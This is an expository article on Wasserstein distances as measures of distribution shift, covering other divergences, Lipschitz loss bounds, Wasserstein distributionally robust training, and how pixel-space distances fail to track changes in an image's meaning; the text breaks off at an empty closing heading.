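# Wasserstein Distances as Measures of Distribution Shift, and Their Limits for Changes of Meaning

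## Distribution shift and the distances used to measure it

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a machine-learning model's training data and the distribution of the data it receives in use. Supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels from labelled examples, rests on the assumption that the two distributions are the same, but they rarely stay the same for long. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, a shop's customers may change their habits, or a camera system tuned in July may have to work in January. Models often lose accuracy when the distribution shifts, so people who deploy them want to know how large a shift they can tolerate.

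Robustness researchers often measure distribution shift with a *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, as though each were a pile of sand. The result depends on how researchers choose to define the distance between two data points. For images, they usually use the difference in pixel values, which is easy to compute but often a poor guide to what a picture shows. This choice causes most of the problems with using Wasserstein distances to measure changes of meaning.

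### Kinds of shift

Write $X$ for an input and $Y$ for its label. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each input-label pair, and it factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y).$$

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) lays out the standard vocabulary, which classifies shifts by the factor that changes. Throughout, the *source* is the training distribution and the *target* is the distribution the model is used on.

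In *covariate shift*, $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The night images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian doesn't change.

In *label shift*, $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. *Distribution shift* (Wong, 2022), a set of lecture notes, uses the example of a model that predicts how many COVID tests will come back positive. The share of positives rises and falls with each wave of the pandemic, while how the infection presents in patients stays roughly constant.

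*Concept shift* is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$, so the same input now calls for a different answer. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) give the example of a spam filter trained on one group of users and applied to a new user. They assume that users generally agree on what spam is. That assumption fails if the new user wants the newsletters that everyone else throws away, because the same email then needs a different label. *Concept drift* is concept shift that arises over time in a stream of data, though some authors use the term for any change over time, and some definitions also require $P(X)$ to stay the same.

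These categories overlap. Label shift nearly always changes $P(Y\mid X)$ too, by Bayes' rule. Suppose 80% of infected people cough and 10% of everyone else does. Even if the disease itself doesn't change, someone with a cough has about a 7% chance of being infected when 1% of the population is infected, and a 47% chance when 10% is. Even textbook examples can be misclassified. Wong classifies as label shift a case in which experts realise that they have been mistaking a dog for a cat, but this is concept shift because the same photograph gets a new label.

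The *support* of a distribution is roughly the region of input space to which it gives positive probability. More exactly, a point belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood of it has positive probability. Going from photographs to clip art changes the support, while going from half dogs and half cats to nine dogs in ten changes only the proportions. Chen and Xia (2026) point out in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a change of support also causes a problem for the definition of concept shift. Where the source has no probability, its $P(Y\mid X)$ can take any value, so it has no definite value to compare with the target's.

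Two further terms describe the content of the data and cut across the factors. A *semantic shift* is a change in what the inputs depict or say, as opposed to how they are rendered. Photographs of the same dog in sunshine and in fog differ in rendering, while photographs of a dog asleep and a dog biting a postman differ in content, even if both are labelled "dog". Researchers who work on detecting unfamiliar inputs use the term more narrowly. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, apply it to a shift in $P(Y)$. In their experiment, which is typical of the field, a model trained on handwritten digits is given pictures of clothing, which belong to none of its classes. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) likewise ties the term to changes in the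 meaning of labels or the make-up of the classes. Under this narrower usage, a change from sleeping dogs to biting dogs is not a semantic shift, because the label is still "dog".

In a *compositional shift*, the inputs combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a training set might contain red squares and blue circles in equal numbers, while the target contains blue squares and red circles in equal numbers. The distribution of colours is the same in both, as is the distribution of shapes, but the joint distributions of colour and shape have disjoint supports.

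### Five measures

Let $P$ be the source and $Q$ the target. The oldest family of measures compares the two probabilities point by point. For distributions over finitely many values, an *f-divergence* has the form

$$D_\phi(Q,P)=\sum_j p_j\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q_j}{p_j}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a long survey, list the common choices. Taking $\phi(s)=\tfrac12|s-1|$ gives *total variation*, which also equals

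$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_{A}\,|P(A)-Q(A)|,$$

the largest disagreement between the two distributions about the probability of any event $A$. Taking $\phi(s)=s\log s-s+1$ gives the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,dx,$$

which is the average, over target data, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each point is under the target than under the source. It is infinite as soon as the target puts probability where the source has none, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes its value. Both formulas use only the ratio of probabilities at one and the same point. How far apart two different points lie appears nowhere in them.

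*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, starts from a *kernel* $k(x,z)$, a function that scores how similar two points are. A kernel implicitly places every point in a (usually enormous) feature space, and MMD is the distance between the average positions of the two distributions there. Statisticians use it to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, as *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) explains. Its square needs only averages of similarities:

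$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)],$$

with $x,x'$ independent draws from $P$ and $z,z'$ independent draws from $Q$. The common Gaussian kernel is $k(x,z)=\exp(-\|x-z\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ sets the scale at which points count as similar. For kernels that mathematicians call *characteristic*, distinct distributions always have distinct average positions, so MMD is zero only when $P=Q$, as *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) sets out.

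Ben-David and colleagues came to the problem from the side of the classifier. They had two complaints about total variation. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it takes in every possible event, including events that have no bearing on the errors of any classifier under consideration. Their *H-divergence* keeps only the events that some classifier in a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$ can pick out:

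$$d_{\mathcal H}(P,Q)=2\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\,\bigl|P(h(x)=1)-Q(h(x)=1)\bigr|.$$

The $\mathcal{H}$-divergence measures how well models of a given class can tell the source and target samples apart. To estimate it, one labels every source example 0 and every target example 1, trains a classifier to separate them, and measures its error $\epsilon$ on new examples. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses the approximation $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors.

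That leaves transport. A *coupling*, or transport plan, is a joint distribution $\gamma$ that pairs source points with target points and has $P$ and $Q$ as its marginals, so that all the sand leaves the first pile and exactly fills the second. Writing $\Gamma(P,Q)$ for the set of all couplings and $d(x,z)$ for the *ground cost*, the cost of moving a unit of probability from $x$ to $z$, the *Wasserstein-1 distance* is

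$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma\in\Gamma(P,Q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\gamma}\,[d(x,z)],$$

the average cost per unit under the cheapest plan. $W_2$ averages the squared cost and takes the square root at the end, which penalises long hauls. Suppose the source has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and the target has half at 1 and half at 2. Shifting everything one step to the right costs 1 on average. So does leaving the mass at 1 alone and carrying the mass at 0 all the way to 2. $W_1$ is indifferent between the plans, but the average squared cost is 1 for the short steps and 2 for the long haul, so only the short steps are optimal for $W_2$.

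According to Chen and Xia's account of the theory, researchers adopted these tools in roughly this order: H-divergence in 2006 and 2010, MMD in 2015, and Wasserstein distances in 2017 and 2018. A very small example explains much of why they looked beyond the f-divergences.

### Two points on a line

Let $P$ put all its probability at 0 and $Q$ put all of it at $a$, with $a\neq 0$. Total variation, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the H-divergence for threshold classifiers then do not depend on $a$. Total variation is 1, because the event "the value is exactly 0" has probability 1 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, because the target has probability where the source has none. The H-divergence is 2, because a threshold between the two points separates them perfectly.

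With a Gaussian kernel and $\sigma=1$, the squared MMD between point masses at 0 and $a$ is $k(0,0)+k(a,a)-2k(0,a)=2-2\exp(-a^2/2)$. The only possible transport plan moves all the mass from 0 to $a$, so $W_1=|a|$ when the ground cost is ordinary distance.

| $a$ | Total variation | KL divergence | H-divergence (thresholds) | Squared MMD ($\sigma=1$) | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | ∞ | 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
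| 1 | 1 | ∞ | 2 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | ∞ | 2 | 2.00 | 5 |
| 10 | 1 | ∞ | 2 | 2.00 | 10 |

Textbooks make the same point with similar examples. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) concludes that total variation can be too crude, *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) contrasts the infinite divergence with a Wasserstein distance that shrinks smoothly to zero, and *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) works through masses at 0 and 10. This comparison sometimes undersells MMD, which still works when the supports do not overlap. MMD levels off only once the points are several multiples of $\sigma$ apart, so a larger $\sigma$ keeps it informative over longer distances. With $\sigma=5$, for example, the value at $a=5$ is again 0.79.

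Real data behave rather like point masses. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), a paper on training image generators, considers two parallel vertical line segments in the plane, a distance $|\theta|$ apart, each with its probability spread evenly along it. Total variation is again 1 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence infinite for every nonzero $\theta$, while $W_1=|\theta|$. The paper argues that natural data often lie on similarly thin surfaces in a space of very many dimensions, and that two such surfaces are unlikely to overlap more than negligibly. Finite samples overlap even less. Two sets of photographs almost never share an identical image, so the total variation between the samples is almost always 1, whether the second set came from the same camera a minute later or from another continent.

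The choice of distance matters in *distributionally robust optimization* (DRO), which trains a model, or chooses a decision, to do as well as possible under the worst distribution in an *ambiguity set*, often a ball of some radius around the training data. A Kullback-Leibler ball around a finite sample can only reweight the examples already in the sample, so it excludes every distribution that contains a new example. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) calls freedom from this restriction the crucial advantage of Wasserstein balls. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) adds that a well-calibrated Wasserstein ball around a sample can serve as a confidence region for the unknown true distribution, while a Kullback-Leibler ball typically cannot. Some other f-divergences have the opposite problem. A ball defined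 by the Burg entropy, a relative of Kullback-Leibler, lets a certain amount of probability move to any point, however extreme.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give an example in which Kullback-Leibler divergence misleads mainly for a reason other than mismatched supports. A camera records an image with too little contrast. They compare the histogram of its grey levels, from 0 to 255, with the histograms of the true image and of a very dark one. By Kullback-Leibler divergence the true image is further from the recording (5.05) than the dark one is (2.33), so any ball large enough to include the true image must also include the dark one. $W_1$ correctly places the true image closer, at 30.7 against 84.0 for the dark one. The divergence compares counts only at the same grey level, so it does not account for levels 100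 and 101 being nearly the same grey. $W_1$ works here because the difference between two grey levels happens to be a decent measure of how different they look.

The Wasserstein distance's theoretical advantage can be small in practice. Caron and colleagues tried to detect pictures of clothing with a model trained on digits, by measuring the distance between the model's output probabilities and a uniform distribution over the classes. They scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random clothing picture as more suspicious than a random digit. The Wasserstein detector scored 85.3%, against 84.5% for Kullback-Leibler and 84.8% for a simple entropy score. These differences are very small and come from one easy benchmark. The outputs were also probabilities over the same ten classes, so the problem of non-overlapping supports hardly arises.

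### From a distance to a bound on the loss

The other attraction of $W_1$ is that it limits how much damage a shift can do. Let $\ell(z)$ be the loss of a fixed model on a data point $z$, and suppose $\ell$ has *Lipschitz constant* $L$, meaning that $|\ell(z)-\ell(z')|\le L\,d(z,z')$ for every pair of points. Take any coupling $\gamma$ of $P$ and $Q$. Since $\gamma$ has the right marginals,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]=\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}[\ell(z')-\ell(z)]\le L\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}[d(z,z')].$$

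This holds for every coupling, so it holds for the cheapest one, and the same argument works with the signs reversed:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\bigr|\le L\,W_1(P,Q).$$

If the loss changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, the average loss on any target at $W_1=0.2$ from the source is at most 0.1 higher than on the source. More generally, if the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the average loss on any distribution in the Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ around the source $P$ is at most $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]+Lr$.

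*Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality* is the theorem that this argument loses nothing beyond what it must. It states that

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le 1}\;\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f],$$

where the supremum runs over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Kuhn and colleagues explain the idea behind it with a sand merchant. The merchant offers to do the moving, buying sand at each origin $z'$ for a price $g(z')$ and selling it at each destination $z$ for $f(z)$. The owner accepts only if $f(z)-g(z')\le d(z,z')$ for every route, since otherwise it would be cheaper to shovel. General duality for transport says that the merchant's best total profit equals the owner's least cost. Now fix the buying prices $g$. The highest selling price the merchant can charge at $z$ is the minimum over $z'$ of $g(z')+d(z,z')$, and a minimum of functions with slope at most 1 itself has slope at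 most 1. Once $f$ has that property, the lowest buying price that the constraint permits is $f$ itself. Two price lists have become one Lipschitz function, which is the formula above. In the two-point example with $a>0$, $f(x)=-x$ attains the supremum, giving $0-(-a)=a$.

No smaller bound holds in general for a given $L$ and $W_1$. For a particular model the bound may be very loose, because $L$ is the steepest slope anywhere, including regions where neither distribution has any mass. Kuhn and colleagues report that for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models, the worst case over a $W_1$ ball equals the bound. For more complicated models, the main concern is the size of $L$. Chen and Xia work out the constant for the usual cross-entropy loss in binary classification. If the model's output probabilities stay between 0.01 and 0.99, the loss can change by up to 100 per unit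 of change in the output, and this figure is then multiplied by the model's own Lipschitz constant. Plain error, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, jumps at the decision boundary and has no finite Lipschitz constant on continuous inputs, so guarantees about accuracy need an additional technique.

Duality also shows that choosing a measure means choosing which functions must have similar averages under both distributions. Total variation, MMD and $W_1$ each take the form of the largest gap between the two averages of a function $f$, and so does H-divergence, up to a factor of 2. For total variation, $f$ can be any function with values between 0 and 1; for MMD with a Gaussian kernel, any function in a unit ball of smooth functions; for H-divergence, the output of any of the chosen classifiers; and for $W_1$, any function with slope at most 1.

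One gap in the bound is easy to overlook. The point $z$ has to include the label. Suppose every source input is $x=0$ with label 0 and every target input is $x=0$ with label 1. The $W_1$ distance between the inputs is zero, and a model that was always right is now always wrong. Chen and Xia make the bookkeeping explicit: for any coupling $\gamma$ of the two joint distributions,

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\bigr|\le L_X\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d_X]+L_Y\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma[d_Y],$$

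with separate costs $d_X$, $d_Y$ and separate Lipschitz constants for inputs and labels. (They go on to add an entropy term, which makes the plan unique, and to correct for the error that comes from estimating the distance from samples.) Ben-David and colleagues face the same gap and fill it with a constant. In their bound the target error is at most the source error, plus half an H-divergence between the inputs, plus $\lambda$, the combined error on both domains of the best single classifier in the class. Their divergence comes from unlabelled data, but $\lambda$ does not. If the labels have changed their relation to the inputs, $\lambda$ may be large, and the bound will be true and useless.

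### The ground cost

A Wasserstein distance requires a cost between points, and any metric can serve as that cost. The Euclidean metric is the usual choice, but the definition doesn't require it, and the points don't need coordinates. Kuhn and colleagues define the distance for an arbitrary metric. Gao and Kleywegt prove their duality theorem for a very broad class of metric spaces and apply it to one whose points are finite sets of event times. They also note that many of the results hold even if the cost of moving from $x$ to $z$ is higher than the cost of moving back. There are workable costs for sentences and graphs too.

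Total variation is itself a transport distance. If moving a unit of mass between any two different points costs 1, the optimal plan leaves the mass the two distributions share in place and moves the rest, and its total cost is the total variation, as *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) notes. The column of 1s in the table is what $W_1$ gives when the ground cost does not depend on how far apart points are. Whether a shift counts as small depends partly on the cost. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* sorts covariate shifts into near and far by a distance $d$ between the input distributions, and a different $d$ can sort the same shifts differently.

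Euclidean distance, the usual ground metric, can be a very poor measure of how much an image's meaning has changed. In black-and-white images 28 pixels on a side, with pixel values of 0 and 1, shifting vertical stripes one pixel wide to the right by one pixel flips every pixel. The distance between the two images is $\sqrt{784}=28$, the largest possible, though hardly anyone would notice the difference. Blackening twenty pixels to close the left side of a 3 turns it into an 8, which changes the right answer, but the distance is only $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5. A Wasserstein distance built on this metric averages both kinds of error over the data.

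The bound contains the product of $L$ and $W_1$, and changing the ground cost $d$ changes both. Multiplying $d$ by ten, for example, makes $W_1$ ten times larger and $L$ ten times smaller, which leaves their product unchanged. A ground cost helps when it places points that need different answers far apart and points that need the same answer close together, because a sensible model can then have a small $L$ without harmless shifts inflating $W_1$. At the extreme, one could define the cost between two points as the difference in the model's loss on them. The bound would hold with $L=1$, but computing the distance would require the target labels, which the bound is meant to avoid needing. Practical ground costs fall between this one and distances between raw pixels, and the question for each is whether it agrees with what matters for the task.

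## A guarantee against every distribution within a Wasserstein ball in pixel space

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to train a neural network so that its average loss stays low on every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the training data. Earlier methods worked only for a limited class of convex losses, which excludes neural networks. For images, the new method's ground cost is the squared Euclidean distance between pixel values. Later researchers have built on this method.

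### From a ball of distributions to a search around each example

Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, $P_0$ the training distribution and $\ell(\theta;z)$ the loss on an example $z=(x,y)$. The goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)],$$

where $W_c$ is the average cost of the cheapest transport plan under the cost $c$. With a squared cost and no square root at the end, $W_c$ is the square of $W_2$, so the radius $\rho$ is in squared units too.

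The supremum runs over infinitely many distributions, and for a deep network nobody can compute it exactly at an arbitrary radius. Sinha and colleagues therefore drop the hard limit and charge a penalty $\gamma$ for each unit of transport:

$$\min_\theta\;\sup_P\;\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\gamma\,W_c(P,P_0)\bigr\}.$$

A large $\gamma$ penalizes movement heavily and corresponds to a small ball. The user now chooses $\gamma$ and finds out the resulting radius afterwards.

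Duality makes the penalty form manageable. Choosing a distribution $P$ and a plan for reaching it amounts to deciding, for each training example $z_0$, where to send its probability. A unit sent to $z$ adds $\ell(\theta;z)$ to the total and costs $\gamma c(z,z_0)$. Where one example's probability goes has no effect on what another's can add, so the worst case sends each example to its own worst destination:

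$$\sup_P\bigl\{\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]-\gamma W_c(P,P_0)\bigr\}=\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)],\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_z\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)\}.$$

A search over all distributions has become a separate search over inputs for each example. The original problem with a hard radius has a dual as well:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\bigl\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\bigr\}.$$

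Suppose the loss is $\ell(z)=z^2/2$ and the only training example is at 3, where the loss is 4.5. With $\gamma=2$, the quantity $z^2/2-2(z-3)^2$ peaks at $z=4$. The example moves by 1, its loss rises to 8, and the penalty for the move is 2, so $\phi_\gamma=8-2=6$. With $\gamma=1$, the example moves to 6. With $\gamma=0.5$, there is no peak because the loss curves upwards as fast as the penalty does, so increasing $z$ always increases the quantity.

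The same holds beyond this example. Let $L_{zz}$ be the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which bounds how sharply the loss can curve ($L_{zz}=1$ in the example). For the squared Euclidean cost, any $\gamma$ above $L_{zz}/2$ makes the search objective strongly concave, so it has a single peak that gradient ascent finds quickly. This requires a smooth loss. Most networks use ReLU activations, which have a kink at zero, and finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard in general. Sinha and colleagues instead use the exponential linear unit, which is smooth.

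Each training step draws an example $z_0$ and runs gradient ascent on its pixels to find the $z$ that maximises $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$, which took 15 ascent steps in the experiments. It then takes a gradient-descent step on the weights, using the perturbed image instead of the original. When $\gamma$ is large enough, the procedure approaches a stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training, though each run takes five to ten times as long.

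### The certificate

If the loss is bounded, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ over the draw of the $n$ training examples,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]+\epsilon_n(t)$$

for all $\theta$, $\rho$ and $\gamma$ at once, where $\hat P_n$ is the training sample. Everything on the right except $\epsilon_n(t)$ comes out of the searches that training runs anyway. The left side concerns the true distribution and every distribution near it, including ones that nobody has seen.

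The certificate is tightest at the radius the perturbations reached, which is their average cost $\hat\rho_n$. In the one-point example with $\gamma=2$, the point moved by 1, so $\hat\rho_n=1$ and the bound is $2\times1+6=8$, which equals the worst average loss within that radius.

The statistical term $\epsilon_n(t)$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues say it may be too large for security-critical use, and their plots of the certificate omit it. They also give a version for a fixed set of test examples that does not need this term but covers only distributions near that set. Both versions bound the average loss but do not directly bound accuracy.

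### What the experiments found

The main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in images 28 pixels on a side. Sinha and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.04 times 9.21, the average Euclidean length of an image. At that setting the search was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, so the condition behind the guarantee nearly held. Their network and the four they compared it with, one trained normally and three with existing adversarial methods, all classified at least 99% of unaltered test digits correctly. Under attacks that made small changes to the pixels, their network made the fewest errors.

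The advantage did not extend to large perturbations, against which networks trained with this method did worse than those trained with other adversarial methods. When the penalty was halved, the search stopped being strongly concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between the methods became less apparent. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the method is another heuristic for large perturbations.

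They also tried the method on a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright by moving left or right. During training they perturbed the state that followed each action. They then changed the physics and counted how many steps the pole stayed up, up to a maximum of 400.

| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
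| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

These are large gains, though the only comparison was with an agent that had no robust training. The ground cost also suits this problem unusually well, because the state consists of the pole's angle and its rate of change. A small change in either is a small change in the situation, which isn't generally true of pixels.

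### A label that can never change

For classification, Sinha and colleagues use the cost

$$c\bigl((x,y),(x',y')\bigr)=\|x-x'\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\},$$

which is infinite whenever the label changes. Every distribution in the ball therefore has exactly the training set's proportions of labels, and an image keeps its label wherever it moves. Using this cost amounts to assuming that no permitted movement changes what the image shows.

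They describe the cost as modelling covariate shift, which is right only if the assumption holds. If the ball is large enough for pictures of 1s to become pictures of 7s, and vice versa, while keeping their labels, it contains a distribution in which every 7 is labelled 1, which is a concept shift.

A simple example shows how large a ball that takes. A black 28-by-28 image with a single bright column one pixel wide is a passable 1. Bright pixels have the value 1 and dark ones 0. Moving the column one pixel to the side darkens 28 pixels and brightens 28 others, so the Euclidean distance is $\sqrt{56}$, about 7.5. Adding a ten-pixel bar at the top turns the 1 into a 7, at a distance of $\sqrt{10}$, about 3.2. Any ball around the image that contains the shifted 1 therefore also contains the 7, still labeled "1", and a network with low loss throughout the ball has to classify that 7 as a 1. Even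 a blank image, at a distance of $\sqrt{28}$, about 5.3, is closer to the original than the shifted 1 is.

A Wasserstein ball limits the average movement over the whole dataset, not the movement of each image. Adding the bar moves an image by a squared distance of 10, so at $\rho=1$ one image in ten can still gain a full bar if the others don't change. Choosing a smaller radius would give up coverage of shifted lines and make these changes rarer, but it would not rule them out.

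There is a hint of the same problem in the MNIST experiment. Sinha and colleagues lowered the penalty until each network misread a given digit. Their own network read an altered 8 as a 3, and they report that its mistakes look reasonable to a human because the perturbations turn one digit into another. They count this as a strength, and it probably is one as evidence of what the network has learned. It also means that a strong enough search reaches images whose original label is wrong.

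Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the assumption on people. They wrote a program that takes a digit, finds a similar training image of a different class, and copies over as few of the differences as it can. In one example, it turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. They also altered 50 digits by hand and showed the results to 40 people. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the program changed the digit that people saw in 37% of cases, and the alterations made by hand did so in 88%.

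They then ran these images through a network proven to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any perturbation of that size. The proof was correct, but it certified answers that people considered wrong. On the program's images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as one would expect from the proof, but agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as guessing would.

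Robust training made this problem worse. Among the images whose meaning had changed, an undefended network agreed with people on 51%, while five robust networks agreed on 8% to 27%. Some of the five were not designed to resist changes that large. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had already reported the same pattern on MNIST. These tests limited the change to each image. A Wasserstein ball limits only the average change, so it contains every dataset made by moving each image no further than the ball's radius, including these cases if the distance measure and limit are the same.

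The problem occurs in photographs as well as in images of digits. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The edited photograph was at a Euclidean distance of 19 from the original, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect distance between images is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. A perfect, or aligned, distance puts every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Given such a distance and one labelled example of each class, you could classify any image correctly by finding the nearest example. A distance can still be much better than Euclidean distance without being perfect.

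### Transport between datasets and transport within an image

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) is easy to confuse with the method of Sinha and colleagues because of its name. Both give robustness certificates in terms of a Wasserstein distance, but Levine and Feizi's distance compares two single images, while Sinha and colleagues' compares two datasets. Levine and Feizi scale each image so that its pixel values add up to 1, then measure how far the brightness must move across the pixel grid to turn one image into the other. In Sinha and colleagues' method, whole images move instead.

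Transport within the image makes the change of meaning five times as large as the harmless shift, while Euclidean distance makes it less than half as large. Moving the bright column one pixel sideways moves all of its brightness by one pixel, so the transport distance is 1. For the ten-pixel bar, I assume that it runs along the top row from the column and that distance is measured by rows plus columns, as in Levine and Feizi. After rescaling, the bar holds 10/38 of the brightness, which has to travel 19 pixels on average, so the transport distance is 5.

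A researcher could use this as the ground cost in a distance between datasets. It would handle small shifts well, but it would still put a C very close to an O, because closing the gap only requires moving a little ink a short way.

### The case for the ball

Despite these problems, the ball has advantages. Unlike a Kullback-Leibler ball, it includes distributions with new examples. Its guarantee holds for a finite sample. It also doesn't require a list of possible shifts, which matters because the most damaging shifts are often ones nobody thought to list.

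It does require a radius. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most earlier theory lets the radius shrink to zero as the sample grows, which protects against overfitting more than against a shift. They bound the excess loss on a specific target distribution $P_T$, given a source $P_S$ and a $W_1$ ball of radius $r$ around it:

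$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;L\inf_{P:\,W_1(P,P_S)\le r}W_1(P,P_T)\;+\;C_2(r)\;+\;C_n.$$

$L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The first term falls as the ball grows towards the target. For example, if the target is 0.5 away and $r=0.3$, the remaining distance is 0.2. The second term is the penalty for caution and rises with $r$, while $C_n$ does not depend on $r$. Under this analysis, the ball is preferable when the size of the shift is roughly known but its direction is not. If the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated, a method that sets an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and limits how fast the loss can grow beyond that level, can do better.

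Some researchers also defend the ball as realistic. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) uses one to generate stress tests for models of tabular data, on the grounds that a small radius limits the change in each feature and avoids implausible records. This is more convincing for tables than for images, since a year of age or a hundred dollars of income means something by itself. But the radius limits only the average change across records. If distance is measured as the change in age, a $W_1$ radius of one year allows everyone to be a year older, or one person in a hundred to be a hundred years older.

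### Criticism of the method and of the ball

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, accept the Wasserstein penalty but argue that the original way of computing the worst case defeats its purpose. The guarantee needs $\gamma>L_{zz}/2$, but $L_{zz}$ is hard to compute for a large network. Even the simpler Lipschitz constant of the network itself is NP-hard to compute, and loose upper bounds reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A penalty large enough to be sure of meeting the condition would keep the perturbed images almost identical to the originals, so the method would in effect reduce to ordinary training.

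With a more useful penalty, the function being maximized for each example has many peaks, and gradient ascent can stop at a poor one. It can also move images farther than necessary. Suppose the search sends image A to A′ and image B to B′, but sending A to B′ and B to A′ would take less total movement. The swap produces the same set of perturbed images with less movement, so the original search had not found the worst case. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose two fixes. One periodically reassigns the perturbed images to the originals so that total movement is as small as possible. The other computes the movement with a type of neural network that cannot produce such inefficient pairings. In their tests on small colour photographs and on control problems, the second gave the strongest overall robustness. Neither fix affects the line-and-bar problem, because both still measure movement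 by Euclidean distance.

Other researchers object to what the sets contain. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling*, Wen and Yang (2025) argue that an ambiguity set should contain only realistic distributions, and that the usual approximations to Wasserstein DRO make models too cautious. In a longer paper, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026), they say that these approximations can admit many invalid distributions. They blame the approximations, but an exact ball has the same fault, as the line and the bar show.

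A milder remedy is to change the ball's shape. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) replaces the ball around an image with an ellipsoid that is long in the directions where the image's nearest neighbours in the data differ most from one another. The paper's example of a change to withstand is a lesion on an X-ray becoming slightly larger or smaller. This is closer to a change of content than random pixel noise is, but the answer should stay the same only if the change doesn't alter the diagnosis.

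### Ambiguity sets built from generative models

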